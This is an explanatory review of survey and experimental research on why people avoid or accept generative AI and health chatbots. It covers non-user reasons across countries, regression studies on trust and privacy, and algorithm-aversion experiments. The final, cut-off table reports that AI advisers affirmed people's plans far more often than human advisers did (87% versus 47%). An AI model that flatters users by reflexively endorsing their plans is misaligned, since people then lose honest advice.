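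These percentages can also be mistaken for shares of a different group. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website, reports that 39% of people who haven't used generative AI said they had no need for it and 4% cited privacy and security. Eurostat's figures for non-users are 64% and 7%, which would be close to 39% and 4% as shares of everyone surveyed, so the website has probably described the wrong group.

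Among non-users in Spain, 23% of students and 53% of pensioners gave not knowing how to use the tools as a reason. Concern about privacy or security varied much less between these two groups, from 40% to 48%. It was lowest, at 23%, among people who did not finish primary school, presumably because many of them knew too little about the technology to worry about where its data goes. In that group, 44% did not know that generative AI existed.

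Use of generative AI falls with age in Europe, as it does in the United States, but more steeply. Across the European Union, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used it in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Denmark has one of the highest rates of use in the Union, but *3 ud af 4 unge bruger generativ AI* (2025), from Danmarks Statistik, puts the figure at only 15% for people aged 65 to 74, compared with 77% for the youngest group.

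### One questionnaire in four countries

Japan's communications ministry (総務省) asked people in Japan, the United States, Germany and China the same questions for *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), a chapter on individuals' use of AI in its annual white paper. People who had never used text-generating AI could choose one or more of nine reasons. These included separate options for unease about quality and unease about leaks, security and safety.

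| Reason for never having used text-generating AI | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed in my life or work | 42% | 48% | 51% | 25% |
| Don't know how to use it | 39% | 19% | 17% | 33% |
| Uneasy about leaks, security or safety | 10% | 20% | 16% | 21% |
| Uneasy about quality | 7% | 13% | 14% | 26% |

Lack of need was the most common reason for not using text-generating AI in every country surveyed except China. Non-users are an unusual minority in China, where 88% of respondents had already used it. In Japan, where only 55% had, non-users were much more likely to say they did not know how to use it than to say they were worried about quality or security. Lessons in using the tools might help four in ten Japanese non-users, while a campaign to reassure them about data leaks would address the concern of about one in ten.

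Only 13% of American non-users in the Japanese survey chose quality as a reason, but 45% of Pew's non-users called distrust of accuracy a major reason and 76% called it a reason of some kind. The populations differ, since the Japanese ministry surveyed people aged 15 to 69 and counted anyone who had ever used text-generating AI as a user, which left 35% of its American sample as non-users. But the question format probably matters more. People choosing from nine options tend to pick the one or two closest to their own reasons. Pew's respondents only had to decide whether each statement was true of them, and "I don't trust them to give accurate information" is easy to agree with.

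Pew's figures better show how many non-users have a doubt at all, while the Japanese ministry's better show how many would bring it up with little prompting. The ministry's wording is more useful for security. In its American sample, 35% had never used text-generating AI, and if 20% of them were uneasy about leaks, security or safety, that is about 7% of the sample. Pew asked a broader question, and 28% of adults gave concern about personal information as a major reason for not using chatbots. The share of Americans who avoid chatbots mainly because they fear a leak is probably closer to 7%, though neither survey measured it exactly.

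### Two South Korean surveys and a Saudi one

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT covered 50,750 people in its 2025 Survey on Internet Usage. According to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site, 55.5% of them had not used generative AI, and 49.5% of these non-users cited lack of interest or need. About a quarter of non-users aged 60 and over gave a separate answer, that they did not know how to use it. The survey included household members as young as three, so the non-users may include some small children.

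A second official survey in 2025, by South Korea's media regulator and a government research institute, produced a different ranking. It covered 4,324 smartphone and internet users aged 18 to 72. Seulgi Son, also of DigitalToday, reports that the most common reason for not using generative AI was not knowing how or finding it hard to learn, at 63.5%. Cost followed at 59.2%, difficulty choosing a service at 59.1%, and concerns about privacy and about ethics at 59.0% each. Lack of need was not among these leading reasons.

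Four of the five figures, those for cost, choice, privacy and ethics, are within 0.2 points of each other. These concerns are unlikely to have kept away almost exactly the same number of people independently, especially as ChatGPT and other chatbots have free versions. Many respondents who agreed with one statement probably agreed with the others too. If so, the high figure for privacy is weaker evidence of a specific concern about privacy than it seems. Pew's results could have the same weakness, although non-users in its survey did reject the suggestion that they feared being judged. One way to address the problem is to use statistical models that test which worries predict intention to use AI.

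The Saudi evidence is much more limited. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) describes a "national survey" of 330 Saudis, but the respondents volunteered through WhatsApp, LinkedIn, X and brochures with a QR code handed out in Riyadh. More than half were under 29, and 93% used generative AI, leaving only 24 non-users. Even if the team had chosen them at random, the margin of error on any percentage would be about 20 points, so the survey cannot rank Saudi non-users' reasons for not using AI.

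It is more informative about the doubts of people who do use AI. About half of respondents aged 18 to 22 named lack of trust as a barrier, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 60, although young adults were among the most frequent users. Concern about privacy was highest among those aged 36 to 44, at 49%. AlDakheel and colleagues found that age accounted for only about 6% of the variation in distrust, so most of the variation was among people of similar ages.

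## Surveys that test which concerns predict use

National surveys can show how common a worry is, but not whether people who have it are less willing to use a chatbot. To test this, researchers ask the same people about several attitudes and how likely they are to use a chatbot. They then estimate how well each attitude predicts intention to use one.

These surveys usually use multiple regression. If people who distrust chatbots also tend to be older, a simple comparison of trusting and distrusting people would mix up the effects of trust and age. Regression estimates how chatbot use differs with trust among people who match on age and every other factor in the model, which researchers call holding the other factors fixed.

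Researchers usually report the results as standardised coefficients, written β. Because questions use different scales, they convert the answers into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If trust has a β of 0.25 and two people match on everything else in the model, the one whose trust is one standard deviation higher will on average have an intention to use a chatbot that is 0.25 standard deviations higher. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, that is 0.3 of a point. A β of 0.25 does not mean that 25% more people would use a chatbot. A β near zero means the attitude adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses the other answers. R² is the share of the variation in intention that all the factors together account for.

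### The models behind the questionnaires

Most of these questionnaires draw on two general models of why people adopt new technology. One is the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. According to *Exploring acceptability of AI-enabled voice assistants and digital AI humans in healthcare* (Miles, Pinckard and colleagues, 2025), acceptance in this model depends mainly on whether people believe the technology will improve their performance and take little effort to use.

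Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) in 2003. It has four main factors:

- expected usefulness, which the theory calls performance expectancy
- expected ease, or effort expectancy
- social influence, meaning whether people who matter to the user would approve
- practical conditions, such as having a suitable device and someone to ask for help

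Neither list includes trust or risk. Researchers added them later, particularly for health, where a wrong answer or a leaked record can do serious harm. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* (Liao, Madeo and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers don't agree on where to place them. Some treat trust and privacy as causes of usefulness and ease, and others as direct predictors of intention. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) counts worries about data as part of expected usefulness, on the grounds that people who fear misuse expect less from a system. The choice affects the estimated effect of privacy because it determines which other attitudes the model holds fixed.

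### A survey of people with long-term conditions

Wu and colleagues ran their survey from January to March 2023. They advertised it on the Facebook page of diabetes.co.uk, a large online community for people with diabetes, and kept 888 usable responses. Three-quarters of those who gave their age were 55 or over. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about their familiarity with AI chatbots said they were only slightly familiar or not at all.

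Only 77 of them (11.4%) believed that chatbots could give accurate medical advice, while 30.1% said no and 58.5% were unsure. Yet 203 people (30.1%) thought they were likely to use a health chatbot in the next 12 months. At least 126 of these likely users (62%) therefore had not said they believed that chatbots could give accurate medical advice.

They may have had in mind tasks that need less medical judgement. Respondents said whether they would prefer a bot or a person for each of six tasks:

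| Task | Prefer a person | Don't mind | Prefer a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking about mental health | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Speaking about general health | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Speaking about sleep | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Speaking about nutrition | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Preliminary analysis | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Collecting symptoms | 46% | 44% | 11% |

Hardly any respondents preferred a chatbot for any task, but for collecting symptoms a small majority either preferred one or did not mind. Mental health was one of the areas where they most strongly preferred a person, but 40% of respondents, including half of those with long COVID, said they would like a chatbot to understand their stress levels and emotional states. Someone could want a chatbot to notice their stress and still want to talk to a person about it.

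Wu and colleagues then used regression to predict how likely people were to use a health chatbot. The model covered 485 people and accounted for 39% of the variation in their answers (R² = 0.388). These are its main results:

| Factor | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a health chatbot | 0.255 | below .001 |
| Comfort with reporting symptoms to one | 0.228 | below .001 |
| Frequency of looking up health information online | 0.198 | below .001 |
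| Familiarity with AI chatbots | 0.169 | below .001 |
| Being a woman | 0.078 | .03 |
| Age | −0.075 | .06 |
| Worry about privacy | −0.032 | .40 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real link. The p-value for privacy is .40, so chance could easily produce that result. Privacy worry could still have a direct effect, but the published confidence interval limits how large it could be. Converted to the same units as β, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.03.

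The regression does not include the question about accurate medical advice. Trust is the closest factor it does include, but people can distrust a chatbot for reasons other than its accuracy, such as who owns it. The survey therefore shows that trust predicts intention, but not how much of that is due to perceived accuracy.

### Why a common worry can fail to predict intention

The result for privacy seems odd, because more than half of the non-users in Pew's survey said concern about their personal information was a major reason they don't use chatbots. At least three explanations are possible.

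Privacy worry may lower people's intention to use chatbots by lowering their trust in them, which statisticians call mediation. Suppose that worry affects intention only in this way, that one standard deviation more worry lowers trust by 0.4 standard deviations (an invented figure), and that one standard deviation more trust raises intention by 0.255, as in the table. Worry then lowers intention by 0.4 × 0.255, or about 0.10. But a regression that holds trust fixed compares worried people only with unworried people who trust chatbots just as much, so its coefficient for privacy is zero. Comfort with reporting symptoms could hide some of the effect in the same way, because people who worry about privacy are probably less comfortable describing their symptoms to a program.

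In *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues report an April 2026 survey of 375 students in China about using AI for mental health support. Greater privacy worry was associated with lower trust (a coefficient of −0.209), and greater trust with higher intention to use the service (0.601), which gives an indirect association of −0.126 through trust. A longer route, in which lower trust was also linked to seeing the service as less useful, added −0.016. The direct coefficient for privacy worry was only −0.086, which leaves out more than three-fifths of the total association of about −0.23.

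However, the invented figure of 0.4 was probably too high. Fan and colleagues found −0.209, and *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* reports a correlation of −0.23 between trust and concern about privacy and risk. *Exploring chatbot trust* gives a coefficient of only −0.089 for the effect of privacy and security concerns on trust. If the Chinese students' figure also held for the diabetes community, the indirect effect of privacy concern through trust would be about −0.05 (−0.209 × 0.255). Mediation through trust could therefore explain why a small effect of privacy disappeared, but probably not a large one.

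Another explanation is that nearly everyone shares the worry. Regression can only use differences between people. If 95 out of 100 patients were extremely worried about privacy, the worry might put off all 95, but there would be too few unworried patients to compare them with reliably. Wu and colleagues do not report how much answers about privacy varied in their sample. In other surveys, the answers varied enough for a strong effect to show up. On five-point scales, the standard deviation was 0.80 among the Chinese students and 0.98 among the American adults whom Liao and colleagues surveyed, with an average of about 3.7 in both groups.

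The survey may also have measured worry about privacy poorly, because Wu and colleagues appear to have used a single question. If respondents had different threats to their privacy in mind, that inconsistency would usually push the coefficient towards zero. Later surveys reduced this problem by asking several questions and averaging the answers.

The mediation explanation also assumes that worry about privacy reduces trust. But distrust of a company may instead cause people to worry about their data, or a general dislike of AI may cause both the worry and the distrust. In either case, it is correct to control for trust or that dislike, and a coefficient near zero means that privacy worry has little effect of its own. The three accounts can produce the same correlations, so a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because better data protection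 would make people more willing to use chatbots only if privacy worry is a cause.

### Privacy, security and accuracy in later surveys

Three other surveys help show whether the weak result for privacy was specific to one diabetes community. Liao and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults in October 2025 about a chatbot that would give information on cancer prevention and genetic risk. Haug and colleagues asked about 1,000 Germans aged 18 to 74 in November 2025 whether they could imagine a chatbot taking their medical history. In *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention*, Yu (2026) surveyed 504 first-year students in China about generative AI in general.

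The table gives each survey's coefficients for predicting intention to use AI. The German figures are for use in a doctor's office. A minus sign always means that people who were more worried were less willing.

| Survey | Trust | Usefulness | Privacy worry | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.26 | not included | −0.03 (not significant) | 39% |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 51% |
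| Haug and colleagues | not included | 0.26 | −0.02 (not significant) | 51% |
| Yu | not included | 0.60 | −0.05 (not significant) | 36% |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 66% |

These coefficients are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the other variables in its model. Still, privacy worry was a weaker predictor than trust or usefulness in every survey that measured them.

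Simple correlations can make privacy look more important because they don't control for other factors. Thompson and Mullins (2025), in *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption*, combined studies from after ChatGPT's release, with a sample of 644, and found a correlation of −0.32 between privacy concern and adoption. Squared, that means privacy concern would account for about a tenth of the variation in adoption. People who worry about privacy seem less willing to use AI on average, but much of the difference overlaps with other attitudes.

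Yu's students are an exception, since even the simple correlation between their privacy worries and their intention to use generative AI was not statistically significant. Mediation does not readily explain that result, because a simple correlation does not control for other variables. Poor measurement is also unlikely to explain it, because Yu averaged four questions about privacy and data, and respondents answered them consistently. The students may have found generative AI so useful for their work that they intended to use it despite their worries.

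Haug and colleagues are unusual in separating privacy from security. They asked about both data protection (fear that personal data will be misused) and data security. On average, answers on both were on the worried side of neutral. Worry about data security predicted lower willingness to use AI in a doctor's office and at home, with a coefficient of about 0.20 in magnitude for each setting. Worry about data protection had almost no effect in either.

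The better supported conclusion is that some worry about data reduced willingness in Germany. This result might suggest that leaks put people off more than what a provider does with their data, but the survey cannot reliably show that. The two answers had a correlation of 0.62, so the regression has to rely on the people who answered them differently. Data protection had also been a significant predictor in an earlier wave of the same survey, in November 2024.

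Yu shows how unstable such results can be. The survey measured worry about privacy and worry about wrong or unreliable answers, which had a correlation of 0.73 after adjustment for measurement error. In one version of the analysis, which included both worries, privacy worry had a coefficient of −0.20. When Yu removed the path from reliability worry to intention, the privacy coefficient changed to 0.05, which was not significant. Yu concluded that neither worry had a stable negative effect.

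Worry about reliability is also the closest these surveys come to a separate test of doubts about accuracy. In Yu's main model, its coefficient was 0.03, and its simple correlation with intention to use AI was weakly positive. One plausible reason is that students who use AI most have seen the most mistakes. Students may also worry about errors but still save time with AI, even after checking its answers.

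By contrast, general trust was the strongest predictor of intention that Fan and colleagues found. They measured it partly by asking whether the information was accurate and the suggestions reliable. The two findings are compatible, because someone can believe that a chatbot is usually right and still worry about the times it is wrong. Intention seems to depend more on the overall judgement than on the worry.

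*Unpacking public resistance to health Chatbots* approaches the question from the other side, by predicting resistance. The survey covered 398 people in China, three-quarters of whom had never used a health chatbot. *Unpacking public resistance to health Chatbots* reports two main routes to resistance:

- Practical barriers predicted a considered intention to resist (β = 0.519). These combined difficulty of use, lack of value and risks such as misuse of personal data.
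- A negative image of chatbots as dangerous or unreliable predicted a readiness to resist if other people were doing so (β = 0.627).

The second route contributed more to people's overall tendency to resist. The paper calls this route irrational, but "unreliable" may be an accurate description of a particular chatbot. The practical barriers combine several concerns, so their coefficient is weak evidence about privacy alone. Taken separately, worry about risk was about as closely linked to the intention to resist in this sample (a correlation of 0.49) as lack of value (0.55) and difficulty of use (0.47) were.

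### Whether official approval makes people more willing

If trust matters more than any particular worry, approval from a trusted institution might make people more willing to use AI. Miles and colleagues asked 472 UK adults about using voice assistants, such as Alexa, for healthcare. 58.7% said they probably or definitely would use one, and 71.2% said they would if the National Health Service (NHS) endorsed it.

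In the published figures, 98 of the 195 people who were unwilling in general said they would use a voice assistant with NHS endorsement. But 39 of the 277 who were willing in general did not say yes to the NHS version. Endorsement seems unlikely to have put them off, so some of the changes in answers probably come from the different answer options. The general question offered only degrees of "will" and "won't", while the NHS question offered "yes", "maybe" and "no".

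Miles and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.04 for endorsement, or 4.93 after adjustment for other factors. Of the people who said yes to the NHS question, 71% were willing to use a voice assistant in general, compared with 29% of those who did not. People who were keen on one version of the idea therefore tended to be keen on the other. The ratio does not measure how much an endorsement would change anyone's mind, since nobody received one. The sample was also young, with a median age of 28, and came largely from a university's students and social media.

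Liao and colleagues did test an endorsement, by randomly assigning people to read different messages about the cancer chatbot. One message emphasised recommendations from the National Cancer Institute, a US government research agency. The others appealed to managing one's own health, which served as the control, to what similar people do or to protecting one's family. These are the average intentions to use the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5:

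| Message | Intention to use | Trust | Privacy concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own health (control) | 2.69 | 2.94 | 3.93 |
| Expert recommendation | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.74 |
| Family | 2.91 | 3.06 | 3.51 |
| Similar people | 2.92 | 3.14 | 3.35 |

The expert recommendation raised neither intention nor trust above the control. People who read about their family or people like themselves were more willing to use the chatbot than those who read the expert message. Among people who read the expert message, intention was 0.38 points higher when the description said a health care team had scripted the chatbot than when it said AI powered it.

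This experiment is better evidence about cause than the NHS question, but it doesn't show that NHS approval would fail. The NHS already treats most people in Britain, whereas few Americans deal with the National Cancer Institute. A line in a message is also a weaker endorsement than a patient's own clinic offering the service. Haug and colleagues found that Germans were more willing to use a chatbot if they thought medical staff would welcome it. This association was stronger for use in the doctor's office (coefficient 0.126) than for use at home (0.064), where no staff are present. Approval from people nearby may therefore matter more than approval from a distant institution, though no study here compares the two directly.

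### The gap between intention and use

All of these surveys measured attitudes and intention at the same time. Someone who has already decided to use a chatbot may rate it as more trustworthy for that reason. Haug and colleagues ran their survey twice, but with different people each time, so they could not see whether anyone became more willing to use a chatbot after they became less worried.

These surveys also relied on self-reports from a single questionnaire. A person who likes AI in general may give favourable answers about trust, usefulness and intention alike, which makes the links between them look stronger. This may partly explain the correlation of 0.73 between trust and intention among the students surveyed by Fan and colleagues. Those students did not try a particular service or read a description of one, so each may have had a different product in mind.

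Most importantly, the surveys tried to predict intention rather than use. Yu asked students about both, and found that intention had a correlation of only 0.24 with the number of days they had used generative AI in the previous month, and of about zero with the time they spent on it each day. Those figures rely on students' memories and compare past use with future intentions. None of the surveys recorded what people typed into a chatbot, which would test more directly whether privacy worries hold them back.

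Electronic health records in Germany show how large the gap between approval and use can be. When Haug and colleagues surveyed people in November 2025, 75% favoured storing the medical history that a chatbot collects in their electronic record. Since January of that year, people with statutory health insurance had received such a record automatically unless they objected, but few were actively using it.

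## Experiments that label the same advice as human or AI

Experimenters can test whether an AI source puts people off a piece of advice by changing only the named source. Everyone reads the same advice, for example about having a colonoscopy, but some readers, chosen at random, see it under a doctor's name and others see it labeled as coming from an AI. Because the words are identical and the groups are alike on average, any reliable gap between their ratings comes from the label. Surveys of intention cannot isolate this effect, because people who trust chatbots differ in many other ways from people who don't.

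Such a gap does not prove that readers are making a mistake. Someone who cannot check a medical claim has to judge it partly by its source, and may have good reason to trust a doctor more than an AI. These experiments measure how much the label matters and do not test the quality of AI advice.

### Forecasts by people and by formulas

Two well-known papers on this subject used statistical formulas instead of chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on forecasts. In one, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before betting, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answers, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next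 ten forecasts or their own. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

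Watching the model lowered people's opinion of it and made that opinion more accurate. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The bonuses imply that the true rate was about 18%. But those who had watched the model kept most of their overconfidence in themselves. They still thought their own forecasts would be that close 33% of the time, when the true rate was about 14%.

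Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true, because the figure was an average of 415 people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

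weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups relied too little on the advice, but the algorithm label reduced the error. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result on attraction, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

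The two papers' findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than they chose a person. Most of Dietvorst's participants also had to choose between the model and themselves, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

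### Medical advice with three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested how such labels affect people's views of health advice. Participants read four short exchanges, each with a patient's question and a reply, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group was told that the replies came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI, and a third that a doctor and an AI had produced them together. Only the third description was accurate, because ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the replies and a doctor had edited and checked them.

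The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230 participants from the United Kingdom, who as a group matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In both studies, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow the advice.

The researchers reported the size of these gaps as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

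d = (average for one group − average for the other) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of answers in the two groups. Dividing by it makes results comparable when one study uses a five-point scale and another a seven-point scale. In the first study, d was 0.28 for reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.43, and 0.27 for empathy. If the standard deviation were one point, the doctor's advice would have scored 0.28 points higher for reliability.

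If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means there is a 58% probability that a random person from the doctor group gave a higher rating than a random person from the other group. With a d of zero, the probability would be 50%. It is calculated as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d ÷ √2. Most people's ratings would therefore look much the same under either label, although the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

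The AI label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. A general dislike of AI would probably have lowered that rating too. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find AI dehumanising, or may think it overlooks their individual characteristics.

Adding a doctor did not make AI advice seem more reliable. In the first study, reliability ratings were 0.29 lower for a doctor working with AI than for a doctor alone, almost the same as the gap between a doctor and an AI. In the survey by Miles and colleagues, people rated a doctor with a chatbot well below a doctor alone for severe illnesses. The exact description may matter, though. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination significantly more when researchers assured them that humans would keep making the decisions.

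At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, not knowing that the link was fictitious. In the doctor group, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the doctor-and-AI group. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. With 410 people in each group, a gap of up to about six percentage points between doctor and AI could have gone undetected. But if the label had affected saving as strongly as it affected willingness to follow the advice (a d of at least 0.31), only about 12% of the AI group would have saved the link.

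The label changed what people said they would do but had no detectable effect on whether they saved a link, the only behavior measured. Saving a link is a weak test because it takes one click and may show only curiosity. The three groups were also offered different services, and someone who would not follow a chatbot's advice might still want to try one.

The second study excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source at the end. Some people miss such labels in everyday life, so the average effect there would probably be smaller. The results may also apply less well to people seeking advice for themselves, because participants judged answers to other people's questions and could not ask about their own symptoms or reply to what they read.

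### Doctors who say they use AI

The same researchers then tested whether AI affects the reputation of a doctor who uses it. For Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults looked at made-up advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were alike except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, while the control version did not mention AI. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

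| Rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating. The smallest effect was on competence when the doctor used AI for administration (d = 0.16), and the largest was on willingness to make an appointment when the doctor used it for treatment (d = 0.41). Even in that case, average willingness remained slightly above the middle of the scale, and many people would therefore still have considered going.

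People thought a doctor who used AI less trustworthy and less empathetic even when the AI was for administration. Doubts about the accuracy of medical AI cannot easily explain this, because software that handles appointments or paperwork does not diagnose anyone. Reis and colleagues suggest other possible concerns, including doctors relying too much on AI, less contact with patients, data protection and rising costs, but the study did not test which of these mattered.

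The control advertisement did not say that the doctor avoided AI, so some of the gap may come from people finding it odd for a doctor to advertise software at all. An advertisement that mentioned a new appointment system without AI would have tested this.

### What the combined studies show

The result of a single experiment may depend heavily on its scenario. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical effect, and three large ones appeared in 2025. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela) analysed how consumers respond to AI. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang) compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of humans doing the same job. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin and seven colleagues) examined when people prefer AI.

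In these analyses, a negative d means people favoured the human. The last column converts each result into the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI.

| Meta-analysis | Effects | People | Average d | Chance that the human rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 | 56% |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 | 54% |
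| *AI aversion or appreciation?*, where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary | 442 in total | 82,078 in total | 0.27 | 42% |
| The same analysis, all other cases | | | −0.50 | 64% |

For Zehnle's result, 0.21 ÷ √2 = 0.148, and 56% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.148. The figure would be 50% if AI and human advice were equally popular, so people slightly preferred human advice on average.

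The three results are not independent, because they draw on much of the same literature. They also include studies that did not use identical text, such as comparisons of a robot with a waiter or an algorithm with a manager.

The effect also varies widely between situations. *Descriptive Statistics*, the detailed results that accompany Zehnle's paper, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect that a new study of this kind would be likely to find. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the same estimates imply that people would favour the AI in about a third of such comparisons. The average effect was −0.80 in transport, −0.45 in law and public safety, −0.19 in health care and −0.12 in business operations.

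The results also depended on whether the AI was compared with an expert. The average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01, or practically no preference, when the human had no expertise. Some of the apparent aversion to AI may therefore be respect for experts. Reis and colleagues compared AI with a doctor, so their results fit the pattern for experts.

#### Change over time

Aversion has weakened. In Zehnle's analysis, the average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence and performance rose from −0.31 to 0.02, and emotional responses from −0.60 to −0.17. People in the recent studies no longer thought AI less competent on average, but they still liked it somewhat less. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, after adjusting for other features of the studies.

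*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, reports that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The detailed results cannot show this, because they treat everything from 2020 onwards as one period and the newest publications date from 2023. Few of the studies can therefore have involved modern chatbots.

#### More realistic studies

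Zehnle and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the effect shrinks as studies become more realistic. It was smaller when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, compared with −0.23 for other measures) and when participants' choices had real consequences for them (−0.16, compared with −0.22). But it was slightly larger in field studies than elsewhere, and larger when people saw images or video instead of only text. None of these four differences was statistically significant.

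Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about behaviour. In their full model, acceptance was 0.27 lower in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, although the simple averages did not differ reliably. Both teams had little evidence from real life, as only 7 of Li's 287 effects came from real-world settings and only 21 of Zehnle's 440 came from field studies. Experiments with customers who deal with actual service bots therefore add important evidence.

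#### Capability and personal treatment

Qin's team proposed that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that the analysis covered 93 kinds of decision. Coders rated each one on both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. For example, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI can match doctors at it, because patients want someone to consider their own case.

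The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for each combination. This version splits the decisions at the median rating for each condition, and positive numbers mean that people preferred AI:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The average was 0.90 higher for tasks at which AI seemed more capable when personal treatment mattered less, but only 0.04 higher when it mattered more. If the pattern holds for chatbots, better accuracy would win over many people who want a fact checked but few who want a diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the paper's co-authors, told MIT that people see themselves as unique and feel that AI cannot understand their situation.

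There are three reasons for caution. The analysis used coders' ratings of the tasks in place of the participants' own opinions, which may have differed. The studies also compared different tasks, and diagnosing cancer differs from forecasting sales in much more than the need for personal treatment. Finally, the newest articles in the analysis date from 2022. People then may have assumed that software treats everyone alike, which is harder to believe of a chatbot that responds to the details they type.

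#### Accuracy and privacy

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the two concerns behind much AI hesitancy. Acceptance was 0.48 higher in studies where AI seemed more capable than humans, after adjusting for the other features. But whether the AI's results were reliable and had few errors, which was measured separately, made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that people care how AI compares with a human, and a low error rate means little to someone who doesn't know how often humans get the same thing wrong.

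Acceptance was 0.23 lower for tasks that involved sensitive personal data, such as medical ones. This may reflect worries about privacy and security, but people often also want personal treatment in such tasks, and Li's model did not include that need as a separate factor.

### Advice in a live conversation

In most of these experiments, people read about an AI or saw a short sample of its work. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people chat with an AI. The final sample of 572 included both decision-makers and advisers. The decision-makers had entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser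 they had.

| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rationality, from 1 to 7 | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

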